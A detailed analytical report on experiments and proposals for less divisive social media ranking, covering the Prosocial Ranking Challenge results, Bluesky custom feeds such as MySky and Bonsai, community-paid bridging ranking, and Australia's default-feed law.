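Jigsaw's software learned to recognise these qualities from comments that people had labelled. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven American raters labelled 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity and respect. The raters met every week to discuss the hard cases, because people often disagree about what counts as respectful. In an early pilot with crowd workers, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 depending on the quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1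 is perfect. Clearer definitions raised the range to between 0.12 and 0.43.

On test data, the finished software scored a comment labeled respectful higher than one without that label 96% of the time. For affinity, it did so 86% of the time. Stray's team dropped a nuance score after finding that it mostly picked out long comments.

Some evidence suggested that ranking by such qualities could work. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024), readers found the comments under political articles more respectful and trustworthy when constructive or curious comments came first than when the newest did. Putting constructive comments first under an article about dining made the discussion seem more informative but no more respectful.

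The three competition winners added posts from outside the user's feed. Their rankings ran without internet access to protect participants' data, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Background Processes*. The teams therefore collected public posts in advance from lists of chosen sources.

Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a user's feed with ones that might surprise them. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model, to find posts that didn't fit political clichés, such as news that Texas was producing more solar power than California. It also compared posts with participants' survey answers on nine issues to find cases where someone would agree with the source but not the post, or the reverse. The theory is that people take an unwelcome argument more seriously when it comes from their own side.

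Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues that both Democrats and Republicans might like. This kept apolitical posts, such as cat videos, from winning every time. A smaller OpenAI model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and its score was the lower of the two. If less than 15% of the feed was political, the ranking added more political posts.

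Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, considered reliable. Half the weight went to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. The software picked stories on subjects the user was already seeing. The added posts made up at most 15% of the posts a user saw each day.

None of these rankings had to withstand manipulation, because nobody outside the project could gain from fooling them. If a platform adopted one that used bridging scores, a campaign could keep asking a chatbot to rewrite an attack as a moving personal story until its score rose. Add News would be harder to fool this way, but it would give the companies that rate news outlets a lot of power over what people see.

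### A service that closes at the end of the year

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will shut it down after 31 December and offers no help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A platform that had built its feed on either Jigsaw ranking would have to replace Perspective's scores by then or go back to its old ranking.

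Relying on Perspective was risky even before the announcement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without clearly announcing each change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of texts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A feed that depended on these scores could therefore change suddenly even if the platform had altered nothing.

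Hartmann and colleagues also cite a test on tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective was poor at identifying the ones human readers considered uncivil. It scored at most 0.33 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Better software might therefore demote hostile political posts more reliably than the Challenge did.

Replacing the service looks feasible. The labelled comments are public, so others can train a new model on them, and a general language model could probably do the same job. But the new scores would not match the old ones exactly, so the result would technically be a new ranking, and someone would have to test it again.

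### What changed for participants

The table compares each ranking with the control group. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the rest in minutes per day.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
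| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The polarization index combines feeling thermometers for both parties with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each. On the thermometers alone, the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, so roughly half of the narrowing came from people liking their own side less, which isn't quite what advocates of bridging intend.

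General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no overall effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much opponents support it.

Surprisingly, Add News did not improve news knowledge, its main purpose. The effect may have differed by party. Across all five rankings, Republicans did worse on the news quiz by 0.15 standard deviations, while Democrats did slightly better. But the researchers compared many subgroups, and some differences like this will appear by chance.

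Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The survey asked, for example, whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform or seen something there that was "bad for the world". The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued.

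Two of the five rankings reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount, but this doesn't show that they worked better than the other three. Demoting toxic posts seems to have helped, for instance, but the difference between the two Jigsaw rankings could be due to chance. Similarly, Diverse Approval's margin of error runs from a fall of 0.046 to a rise of 0.024, so its true effect could be as large as the estimate for Add News.

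It was also a weak test of the idea of diverse approval. The ranking used a language model's predictions of which posts people from both parties would approve of, rather than their actual approval, and the team did not systematically check these predictions. Real reactions from people who disagree might pick out better posts. Until 7 November, the ranking could also insert posts up to five days old, which may have made X feel stale.

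### Did engagement really hold up?

The article's subtitle claims less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". Before the later rankings started, the team registered its outcomes so that it couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. That plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), defined active time as the total across all three platforms. The total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%. The margin of error runs from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of less than 1%, so active time may not have fallen at all, or it may have fallen enough to worry a manager.

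The total matters less than the change on each platform, because no company owns all three and Meta does not benefit from a gain on X. Participants spent an average of about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting only time on a computer. Relative to those averages, time fell by about 7% on Facebook and about 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. Facebook's loss was slightly larger than the roughly 5% drop that followed the removal of reshares in the 2020 trial.

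Diverse Approval was the only one of the five rankings that didn't reduce time on Facebook, but it cut time on X by about 17% and had no clear effect on polarization.

There is also something odd about the combined figures for time. The article's tables give almost exactly the same numbers for all five rankings together as for the two Jigsaw rankings alone. A simple average of the five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. (For polarization, by contrast, the average of the five matches the combined result.)

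The statistical model may be responsible. It compares people only if they were equally far into the experiment on the same date. Time in the experiment is counted from September for the control group and the Jigsaw rankings, but from October for the other three rankings, so users of those three may have had almost nobody to be compared with. If so, the widely quoted gain of 0.32 minutes on X describes the Jigsaw rankings and hardly reflects the large loss under Diverse Approval.

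The case is better for X, where participants spent about 16% more time when toxic posts were demoted and constructive ones promoted. This is unexpected because time spent fell in both earlier extension experiments that demoted or hid hostile posts. Adding constructive posts at the top may make up for what people miss, or some participants may have moved from Facebook to X, since the extension changed both at once. The Ranking Challenge team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

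The experiment also changed all three feeds at once, so it can't show which platform's change reduced polarization. Among people who hadn't been using X, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. X may therefore have mattered most, but the difference could be due to chance.

The extension also didn't cover phones. A participant who got bored with the new Facebook feed on a laptop might have opened the old one on a phone, and the data would show this as lost time. So the losses on Facebook and Reddit may be overstated. The article's abstract makes a weaker claim than its subtitle, that such changes need not always conflict with a business built on engagement, and the results for X support this weaker claim.

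### How firm is the fall in polarization?

The registered plan listed ten primary outcomes. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant through luck alone. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to 0.5%. Judging by the published estimates, a fall in polarization this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so it does not meet the stricter threshold. The slight decline in user experience with the new feeds does, at about 0.2%, and is the survey result least likely to be due to chance.

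That correction is severe, and it treats polarization as just one of ten outcomes, though four of the five rankings aimed to reduce it. All five estimates also point toward less polarization. But the rankings share a control group, so if the people in it happened to become more hostile for some other reason, all five would appear to reduce polarization.

The thermometer result is less certain than the index result. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so it isn't significant at the 5% level on its own. The comparison with two and a half years of rising polarization depends on the thermometer result.

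Survey responses fell from 5,700 in the week before the election to 3,739 before the inauguration in January. The team's plan had allowed for as many as 12,000. About half of the participants completed at least one of the two surveys. People dropped out at similar rates under every ranking, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But the results describe only the half who answered, from a group that had already agreed to install the researchers' software.

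Stray and colleagues argue that a small effect still matters if it lasts. Other interventions, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, reduce the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but they usually happen only once, and the benefit fades. A platform, however, can keep using a new ranking indefinitely.

This is a good argument for ranking in general, but the experiment only partly supports it. The published estimate averages the two later surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded between them. For the three rankings that started in October, the first of these surveys came only one or two weeks after the change on Facebook. The second, in January, came after three to four months, long enough for much of the novelty to wear off, but the effect by then might have been smaller than the average.

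The researchers' second reply, that a platform would get a larger effect than they did, is most persuasive about phone use. Half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded about nine minutes a day on the three sites. Even if people overestimate their use, the trial changed only a small part of what they saw. We can still only guess how much the effects on writers and friends would add.

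The third reply is that the result agrees with earlier work. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees found by Piccardi's group and with a fall of 0.96 degrees in Levy's older Facebook experiment, in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side. But Piccardi's figure covers only added warmth towards opponents, while the Challenge's also includes cooler feelings towards one's own party. If the thermometer ratings moved in the same proportions as the index, warmth towards opponents rose by only about 0.7 degrees in the Challenge.

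The Challenge's effect of 0.027 standard deviations is small enough that Meta's 2020 trials could have missed it, so the two results conflict less than they might seem to. Apart from Piccardi's larger result, the experiments suggest that changing part of one person's feed for a few months has a small effect at best.

### What an independent test costs

In the original call, Stray and colleagues expected to spend about $50,000 on recruiting and paying participants for each ranking. By shortly after the election, the whole project had cost almost $1 million, or nearly $200,000 per ranking, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. More than $400,000 of that went to software. About 50 people worked on the project, including the judges and the teams that didn't win.

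Recruitment was the other big expense. The team had budgeted $20 for each person who installed the extension, but advertising on social media in an election year cost $50 to $90 per installation. The team then turned to a dozen market research firms and spent $60 to $65 per participant, including payments for the surveys. The researchers say they essentially used up the industry's supply of suitable people for a few weeks.

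The engineering was also harder than expected, and the team finished the software two months late. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a ranking had to process up to about 300 posts within half a second, which ruled out the largest language models. Facebook sends posts in groups of five, so the extension had to rank the first ten and fetch the rest in the background.

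The experiment also had technical failures. At first, Diverse Approval worked only for people who reached X through x.com, not twitter.com. The software that rated new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed around 12 January, in the middle of the final survey, so participants got old posts for the rest of the month. Because of another bug, only a third of users received emails about the midterm survey until the day before the election. These problems probably weakened the rankings' measured effects by an unknown amount.

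The team thinks it could halve the cost per participant next time, and it can reuse the software. But the effects are so small that a similar experiment would need roughly 13,000 participants, split evenly between a single ranking and a control group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.027 standard deviations. At the Challenge's cost per participant, that would come to about $800,000, excluding software development.

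Platforms can run such tests far more cheaply. Facebook tested its interest survey on more than 10 million users without recruiting any of them. Outsiders can show that an idea is worth trying, but they can hardly afford to compare dozens of versions and improve the best ones, as platforms do every week. Several members of the Challenge's team are therefore building ranking software for Bluesky, where outsiders can offer people a new feed without a browser extension.

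## Bluesky: feeds that outsiders can build

Bluesky looks much like Twitter did, with short posts, follows, likes, replies and reposts. But anyone can write a program that ranks Bluesky's posts and offer the resulting feed to other users, so people can try a new ranking objective without a browser extension or the company's permission. According to Knight Lab's *Bluesky*, the network had over 44 million users in May 2026 and more than 100,000 user-built feeds, though many people who signed up did not keep using it.

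### From public posts to a custom feed

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open set of technical rules for storing and exchanging posts. Almost everything on the network is public, including who likes what. AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed* describes custom feeds as services that provide algorithms to users. They work roughly like this:

1. The builder's program reads the public stream of new posts and stores the ones it may need.
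2. It picks candidates and orders them by whatever rule the builder likes, such as newest first, predicted likes or approval from both political camps.
3. A user finds the feed in the app's "Feeds" tab and adds it. They can also remove Discover, Bluesky's own algorithmic feed, as Suder (2024), in *A complete guide to Bluesky*, explains.
4. Each time the user opens the custom feed, the app asks the builder's program for a list of posts. Bluesky then fills in the text and pictures.

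One popular custom feed, For You, uses a simple rule. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently, according to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*. Willison (2026) reports that about 72,000 people use it and that its developer runs it from a gaming PC in a living room.

This setup removes two limits of the browser-extension experiments. Custom feeds work on phones, and their builders can choose posts from the whole network. *Paper Skygest* (2026), about a Bluesky feed for academic papers, notes that an extension has access only to the posts the platform has already picked, which makes it easier to push bad posts down than to bring good ones up. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that open networks therefore allow a new kind of study, in which independent researchers change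 a working part of a live network. Until now, they had to choose between simulations, surveys, extensions and partnerships with a platform.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

The largest such experiment so far appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and colleagues recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant had one of three feeds, assigned at random:

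- an engagement-based feed, which imitated the ranking on platforms like X and Facebook
- a chronological feed, for comparison
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of politically extreme and very active users

The researchers also analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Nearly a quarter of Bluesky's posts were political and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an account from Brady's business school.

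The engagement-based feed showed people much more conflict than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content increased by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight gives a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts, so the 80% can't apply to both and probably refers to outrage. If the chronological feed had the same share of political posts as the whole network, a 57.3% increase would raise them from about 24 in every 100 posts to about 38.

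People with the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. Neither university account reports a change in affective polarization, which is how participants themselves felt about their opponents.

Participants with this feed were also worse at judging what their network considered acceptable, but the two accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Kellogg's version seems more likely because both accounts call the result unexpected, and Brady had earlier theorized that seeing more toxicity makes people think others accept it. Brady's explanation, according to Kellogg, is that toxic posts often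 come with arguments in the replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and its users judged the norms more accurately. After the election, they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Brady concludes that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users happy may be overstated. But the university accounts don't give the size of the difference, and a company that sells ads also needs to know whether people scroll for as long. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, participants' experience got slightly worse under the new rankings.

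The accounts of the experiment also leave it unclear how much better the diversified feed was than the chronological one, which also reduced exposure to contentious content. So the experiment supports the claim that engagement-based ranking makes a feed angrier more strongly than the claim that the diversified feed is the best remedy. The diversified feed would matter most to a platform that wants to recommend posts from strangers, which a chronological feed of followed accounts can't do.

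None of the feeds significantly changed what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or highly moralized posts. Brady thinks this suggests that small fringe groups produce most of the extreme material and most of the reactions to it, and that engagement-based ranking shows it to everyone else. Facebook's researchers had seen something similar among hyperactive users, and their "Sparing Sharing" proposal was an early version of the same remedy.

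The diversified feed's resistance to manipulation would depend on how it ranks posts, which Kellogg and Northwestern again describe differently. In Kellogg's description, Brady says that the researchers made no decision about content and only evened out the influence of users. Northwestern's description adds that the algorithm lowered the probability of toxic posts and raised that of constructive dialogue. If the ranking is based only on accounts, an operator could get around it by spreading the same attacks over fifty accounts that each post once a day. The same ranking would reduce the reach of an honest volunteer who posts fifty times a day about a local flood. Checking the text as well would help against the attacks.

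The participants chose to be on Bluesky, which leans left, and they used it during an unusually tense two months. The researchers built their own imitation of an engagement-based feed, so the 37% and 80% figures don't measure what X or Facebook does.

### MySky: a feed with sliders

Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University have since built a feed that users can adjust themselves, whereas Brady's participants did not choose theirs. They first called it GreenEarth, but most people thought it was about climate change, so the team renamed it MySky in August 2026. It had over 60,000 daily users at the time (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*).

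MySky shows users a settings panel that follows the order in which the software works. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show the panel with these values:

| Stage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Where posts come from | Followed accounts 30%, posts that those accounts liked 20%, authors and topics the user has liked 25%, popular posts 25% |
| How old they can be | Up to 7 days |
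| Ranking | Engaging 0.50, constructive 0.50 |
| Final adjustments | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics |

The four sources compete, so raising one lowers the others. Politics has its own slider. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and why it ranks where it does.

The "engaging" score predicts whether a particular user will like, share or comment on a post. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the "constructive" score rewards qualities such as reasoning and respect and penalizes qualities such as scapegoating and toxicity. An angry post can still get a high constructive score if it gives reasons.

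In a simplified example with invented scores, the result is a weighted sum like X's:

| | Engaging | Constructive | Equal weights | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jibe at a politician | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | **0.74** |
| A reasoned criticism of the same politician | 0.5 | 0.7 | **0.60** | 0.52 |

With the default weights the criticism comes first. A user who moves the engagement weight above 0.625 gets the jibe first instead.

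In AT Protocol's *MySky*, Stray cites the Challenge as evidence that bridging feeds reduce affective polarization. But of the Challenge's two rankings that used bridging scores, only the one that also demoted toxic posts had a statistically significant effect. MySky penalizes toxicity too, but it mixes the result with its own engagement prediction and draws on different posts, so the Challenge's estimate may not apply to it. The number of daily users is good evidence that people will tolerate such a feed, and perhaps like it, but doesn't show how many of them have ever moved a slider.

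As of September, MySky's constructiveness score relied on classifiers from Perspective, a Jigsaw service that closes after 31 December. The team has been working on a language model that would score posts against a written request. This model could replace Perspective and would also let users describe the feed they want in their own words.

### Bonsai: a feed from a written request

Researchers at Princeton have tried a tool that turns a written request, such as "I want to see all posts related to US college basketball", into a Bluesky feed in four steps (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, *Bonsai*, 2025).

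A language model reads the request and suggests sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, along with topics to include or limit. The user can edit all of these. Bonsai then collects up to 100 posts from each source from the past four days and checks for new ones every half hour. The language model gives each post a relevance score from 0 to 10. Posts that fit a strong preference get 8 to 10, those the user wants less often get 1 or 2, and anything the user never wants to see gets 0 and is left out of the feed.

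To set the final order, Bonsai sorts the posts into three lists, by relevance, age and popularity (likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies). A post earns points for its place in each list, and the user chooses how much each list counts. Because only the place matters, a post with a million likes can't outweigh everything else, as posts with very high scores did on Facebook.

El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai in the summer of 2025 with 15 Bluesky users, who built 36 feeds and used them for a median of 11 days. All but one of the users were academics, so the results are more useful for spotting problems than for predicting how many people would want such a tool. Separate raters compared 420 posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions. They judged that 70% of the posts were relevant and that the feeds should have excluded 7%.

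Several participants enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying that they would get more of the same. The developer Adam Wiggins, who built a Bluesky feed for a single user, also found that likes are often social gestures. Wiggins trained the feed on past likes anyway, and came to see why big platforms rely on past behaviour more than on the accounts people choose to follow.

Participants found it hard to put what they wanted into words. One wanted a feed that matched their sense of humour but couldn't describe it. Another asked for posts by people living nearby, which Bonsai couldn't provide because it had no location data. Four of the 15 put in a lot of work and thought it worthwhile, and five were content with their first feed after minor edits. The other six were disappointed with their first attempt and either abandoned it or built a different feed.

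A tool like this is still much easier to use than what came before. One experienced builder made a feed in five minutes with Bonsai and estimated that it would have taken hours elsewhere. Bluesky has also made its own tool, Attie, which builds feeds from typed commands (Perez (2026), in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*). Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, put the controls inside the feed so people can adjust it as they browse. Users felt more in control, but Choi and Chandrasekharan call usability a major barrier to adoption.

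### Who would choose a calmer feed?

One argument for letting outsiders build feeds is that it spreads the power to decide what counts as constructive. Facebook makes that decision for billions of people, whereas a Bluesky user who dislikes MySky's definition can turn it down or switch to another feed without losing their followers. Researchers can also test new ideas more quickly, because they can offer them to willing users without first persuading a platform to run them.

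But users have to opt in to these feeds, and those who do may need them least, because people who look for a feed that rewards curiosity and respect are probably not the ones insulting strangers. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but that the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. YouGov didn't ask about constructive feeds, but the results suggest that the people most exposed to the usual ranking are the least keen to give it up.

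Users may also choose a more divisive feed. MySky lets them turn constructiveness down, and one Bonsai participant asked for neutral sources but added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Others asked for no politics at all, an option that For You also offers. These preferences are reasonable, but following them would produce much the same result as the simulation by Milli and colleagues, in which a feed built on stated preferences became more pleasant mainly by dropping posts from the other political side.

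Stray and DiResta answer, as Ovadya does, that no ranking is neutral, so the realistic alternative to letting users choose is having a company choose for them out of sight. I find this convincing as a reply to people who object to any ranking by constructiveness. It is less convincing as a reply to the worry about divisive choices, which the default settings probably do more to address. Users who never open the panel get equal weights, which is a big change from ranking by engagement alone. But this means MySky's team still decides for most of its users, although more openly than Meta does.

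Cost is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. AT Protocol estimates that running all of MySky's software costs thousands of dollars a month, because it has to analyse every post on the network as it arrives. The For You feed can run on one PC because it looks mainly at likes. But even at $6,000 a month, MySky would cost only 10 cents per daily user, and other builders can use its service instead of running their own copy. The source of the money is a harder problem than the amount. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* advertises a tool that lets people build feeds without writing code and earn money from ads and sponsorship, but a builder who depends on ads has the same reason as Facebook to keep people scrolling.

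Bluesky's openness helps both manipulators and the people looking for them, as it does with Community Notes. Because likes on Bluesky are public, outsiders can look for accounts that act together, which they can't do on Facebook. Bluesky also has thousands of feeds, so a manipulator gains less from manipulating any one of them.

MySky's most serious limitation is its size. Its 60,000 daily users are about one for every 700 Bluesky accounts (many of which are dormant), and Bluesky is itself small next to Facebook, so no politician will write differently to please them. Bluesky also leans left, which makes it a poor place to test approval across the American party divide because it has few users on the right. Tech and Social Cohesion, a newsletter on peacebuilding and technology, points out that Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi have different divides in any case. It describes a longer-term plan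 for MySky to find groups talking past each other within a community and look for posts that both respond to.

The team hopes to bring MySky to other platforms. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) says the aim is to "lead by showing" and invites other builders to steal the algorithm. A working public example makes it harder for a company to claim that such a feed can't be built or that nobody would use it. But a large platform's decision to copy it will depend more on how the change would affect its income, which a feed on Bluesky can't test.

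## Changing what platforms are paid or required to do

A large platform that adopted a calmer ranking would risk losing some of its users' time to rivals. In the 2020 trials, people who got a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. If a whole platform's users did the same, advertisers would presumably follow.

Suppose people spend 100 minutes a week on each of two similar apps. If one app switches to a calmer ranking, its users spend 10 fewer minutes there. They spend 6 of those minutes on the rival app and 4 away from their phones. The table shows the minutes a company gets in each case (all the numbers are invented).

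| | Rival keeps engagement ranking | Rival switches too |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps engagement ranking | 100 | 106 |
| Company switches | 90 | 96 |

The company loses 10 minutes by switching to the calmer feed, whatever its rival does. A rule that applied to both would reduce the loss to 4 minutes, but both companies would still prefer the old ranking. Unless the calmer feed keeps enough users in the long run, someone has to pay the companies for those 4 minutes or force them to accept the loss.

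Meta seems to think that restricting its platforms alone would put it at a disadvantage. In August 2026 it settled a lawsuit over features of Instagram and Facebook that allegedly drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. The coalition behind the settlement included 51 attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General. Newsday (2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. But roughly 30% of the money, over $5 billion, falls due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments, as EPIC, an American privacy group, explains. This gives the states a reason to pursue those companies. AEI's *Unpacking Meta’s massive settlement with state attorneys general* points out that matching changes would reduce any competitive disadvantage to Meta.

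### Charging communities for common ground

In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose a way for platforms to earn money from an objective other than engagement. Glen Weyl is an economist at Microsoft, and Luke Thorburn helped to develop bridging-based ranking. They argue that platforms use the ties between people to choose posts, then weaken those ties by maximising engagement for advertisers. On the platform they describe, communities would pay for posts that strengthen these ties. They offer the design as an illustration for platform builders to adapt.

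The platform first maps its users' communities. Some are groups that people have openly joined, such as a church or a trade union, and others are clusters of people with similar attitudes. Everyone belongs to several communities, and each community is divided because its members also belong to different communities outside it. The map is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of people instead of just two. It can represent many divides at once, whereas Community Notes gives each rater a single position.

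The platform then scores posts in two ways for each community. A post is bridging if it wins agreement across the community's internal divisions, and balancing if it helps to represent those divisions fairly. Both ideas come from the Hutchins Commission, which drew up standards for the American press in 1947. By Weyl and colleagues' summary, the commission defined news as what people across a diverse society can agree on, and wanted divisive opinion represented with balance. The researchers would calculate the scores by building on the methods behind Polis and Community Notes.

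Suppose a teachers' union has equal numbers of city and village members. A guide to new pension rules that 70% of each group approves of bridges the two groups. An argument for moving money to village schools persuades 85% of village teachers and 20% of city teachers, and a city teacher's reply persuades the same percentages in reverse. Neither of these posts bridges the groups, but a feed that shows both lets each side be heard.

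Balancing partly answers the objection that ranking by diverse approval buries protest, because a divisive post can still earn a place. But somebody has to decide how much attention such posts should get, and whether a faction with 3% of the members gets 3% of the attention or more.

Users would see the results as labels on posts, which Weyl and colleagues call social provenance. The pension guide might carry a label saying that city and village teachers both accept it. The labels matter because people can't act on an agreement they don't know about. In the article's example, people from around the world may all know English, but they can't use it together until they realise that the others know it too. Labels could also correct the opposite mistake of assuming that everybody agrees with a viral post.

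The last step adds payments. Individuals and communities pay subscriptions, and the ranking gives more weight to the posts they value. Advertisers can target communities that consent in exchange for payment or extra weight. Creators earn ranking weight or revenue for posts that bridge or balance. The platform supports new and underserved communities until they can pay.

In a simplified version with invented scores, a teacher belongs to the union and to a football club's supporters. Each post's total is its bridging score in each community multiplied by that community's weight:

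| | Union score | Club score | Equal weights of 1 | Union pays to double its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension guide | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.59 | **1.08** |
| Match report | 0.05 | 0.64 | **0.69** | 0.74 |

### Who would pay, and for what

Employers seem the most likely first customers. Weyl and colleagues point out that work platforms such as LinkedIn already have commercial relationships with organisations and could charge them to give prominence to posts that bring their staff together. A company whose engineers and sales team barely talk might well pay for that, but it might also pay to make complaints about management less visible.

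It is harder to get people to pay for reducing hostility among Americans, because they would benefit whether or not they subscribed. A 5% fall in ad views would cost Meta about $3 billion a quarter, and replacing that would take 200 million subscribers paying $5 a month. Foundations or governments could pay instead, but they would then be buying influence over what people read.

Rich groups could buy some reach. A community's payment makes posts more prominent for its own members, and the posts still have to bridge or balance its factions, so a wealthy donor could not simply pay to put an attack in front of strangers. But the union in the example bought space that the football club lost, and a union that couldn't afford the higher weight would have stayed below the match report. Subsidies could help poorer communities, but someone would have to decide which ones deserved them.

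A bigger weakness is that a post can bridge divides within one community by attacking another. Post P, the attack on Red politicians in the earlier example, had 95% approval among Blue users. Moderate and radical Blues must both have liked it, so it would count as excellent bridging within the Blue community, and the Blue party would gladly pay for more posts like it. Weyl and colleagues want platforms to help people form communities that cut across divides like the one between Red and Blue. Those communities would counter such attacks only if they had enough weight to compete with the party, which probably has more money for this than a town or a choir.

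Manipulators could also invent a whole community, with fake accounts on both sides of a made-up dispute, and have them all agree on one post. Subscriptions would make this more expensive, though subsidies for emerging communities would offset some of the expense. A false label of agreement between two factions may also persuade readers more than a few thousand purchased likes.

### Australia's choice of default feed

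Governments can require changes instead of paying for them. On 25 November 2026, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The Act sets minimum safety standards for online services, including games and AI chatbots. The government has announced a 12-month transition.

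The prime minister and the communications minister, Albanese and Wells, say in *My feed, My Way* that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users over 16 will be able to choose between personalised recommendations and posts from the friends and creators they follow. The government calls this a "neutral choice", according to FBC News' *Choice, not censorship* (2026). The promise is weaker than the chronological default that some coverage has described.

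The choice is also not in force yet. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the September draft, explains that the draft did not mention the choice directly, and that the minister would create it through a general power to require "user empowerment tools". GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) reports that the vote gave the minister the necessary powers. Further rules will specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work.

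The main change is that the user's choice should last between visits. An app may already have a "following" tab but return the user to recommendations at every visit. GeekRadar notes that the government's description doesn't specify how a platform should order the posts from followed accounts. A platform might still rank them by predicted replies.

The government presents the measure mainly as a way to give people control. In the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Press conference, Canberra*, Albanese said it was "not about giving government control" but about giving it to people, and Wells complained of "unregulated product testing on Australians". The safety case is weaker. The Rundown's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* points out that feed choice has not yet been shown to reduce addiction or harmful exposure. The Facebook trials also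 found no effect of a chronological feed on affective polarization.

According to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta and other companies have repeatedly responded to such plans by saying that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but always engage less when they get a chronological one. Hutchinson asks whether this decline is bad. It is for the companies, but someone who wants to scroll less may be better off.

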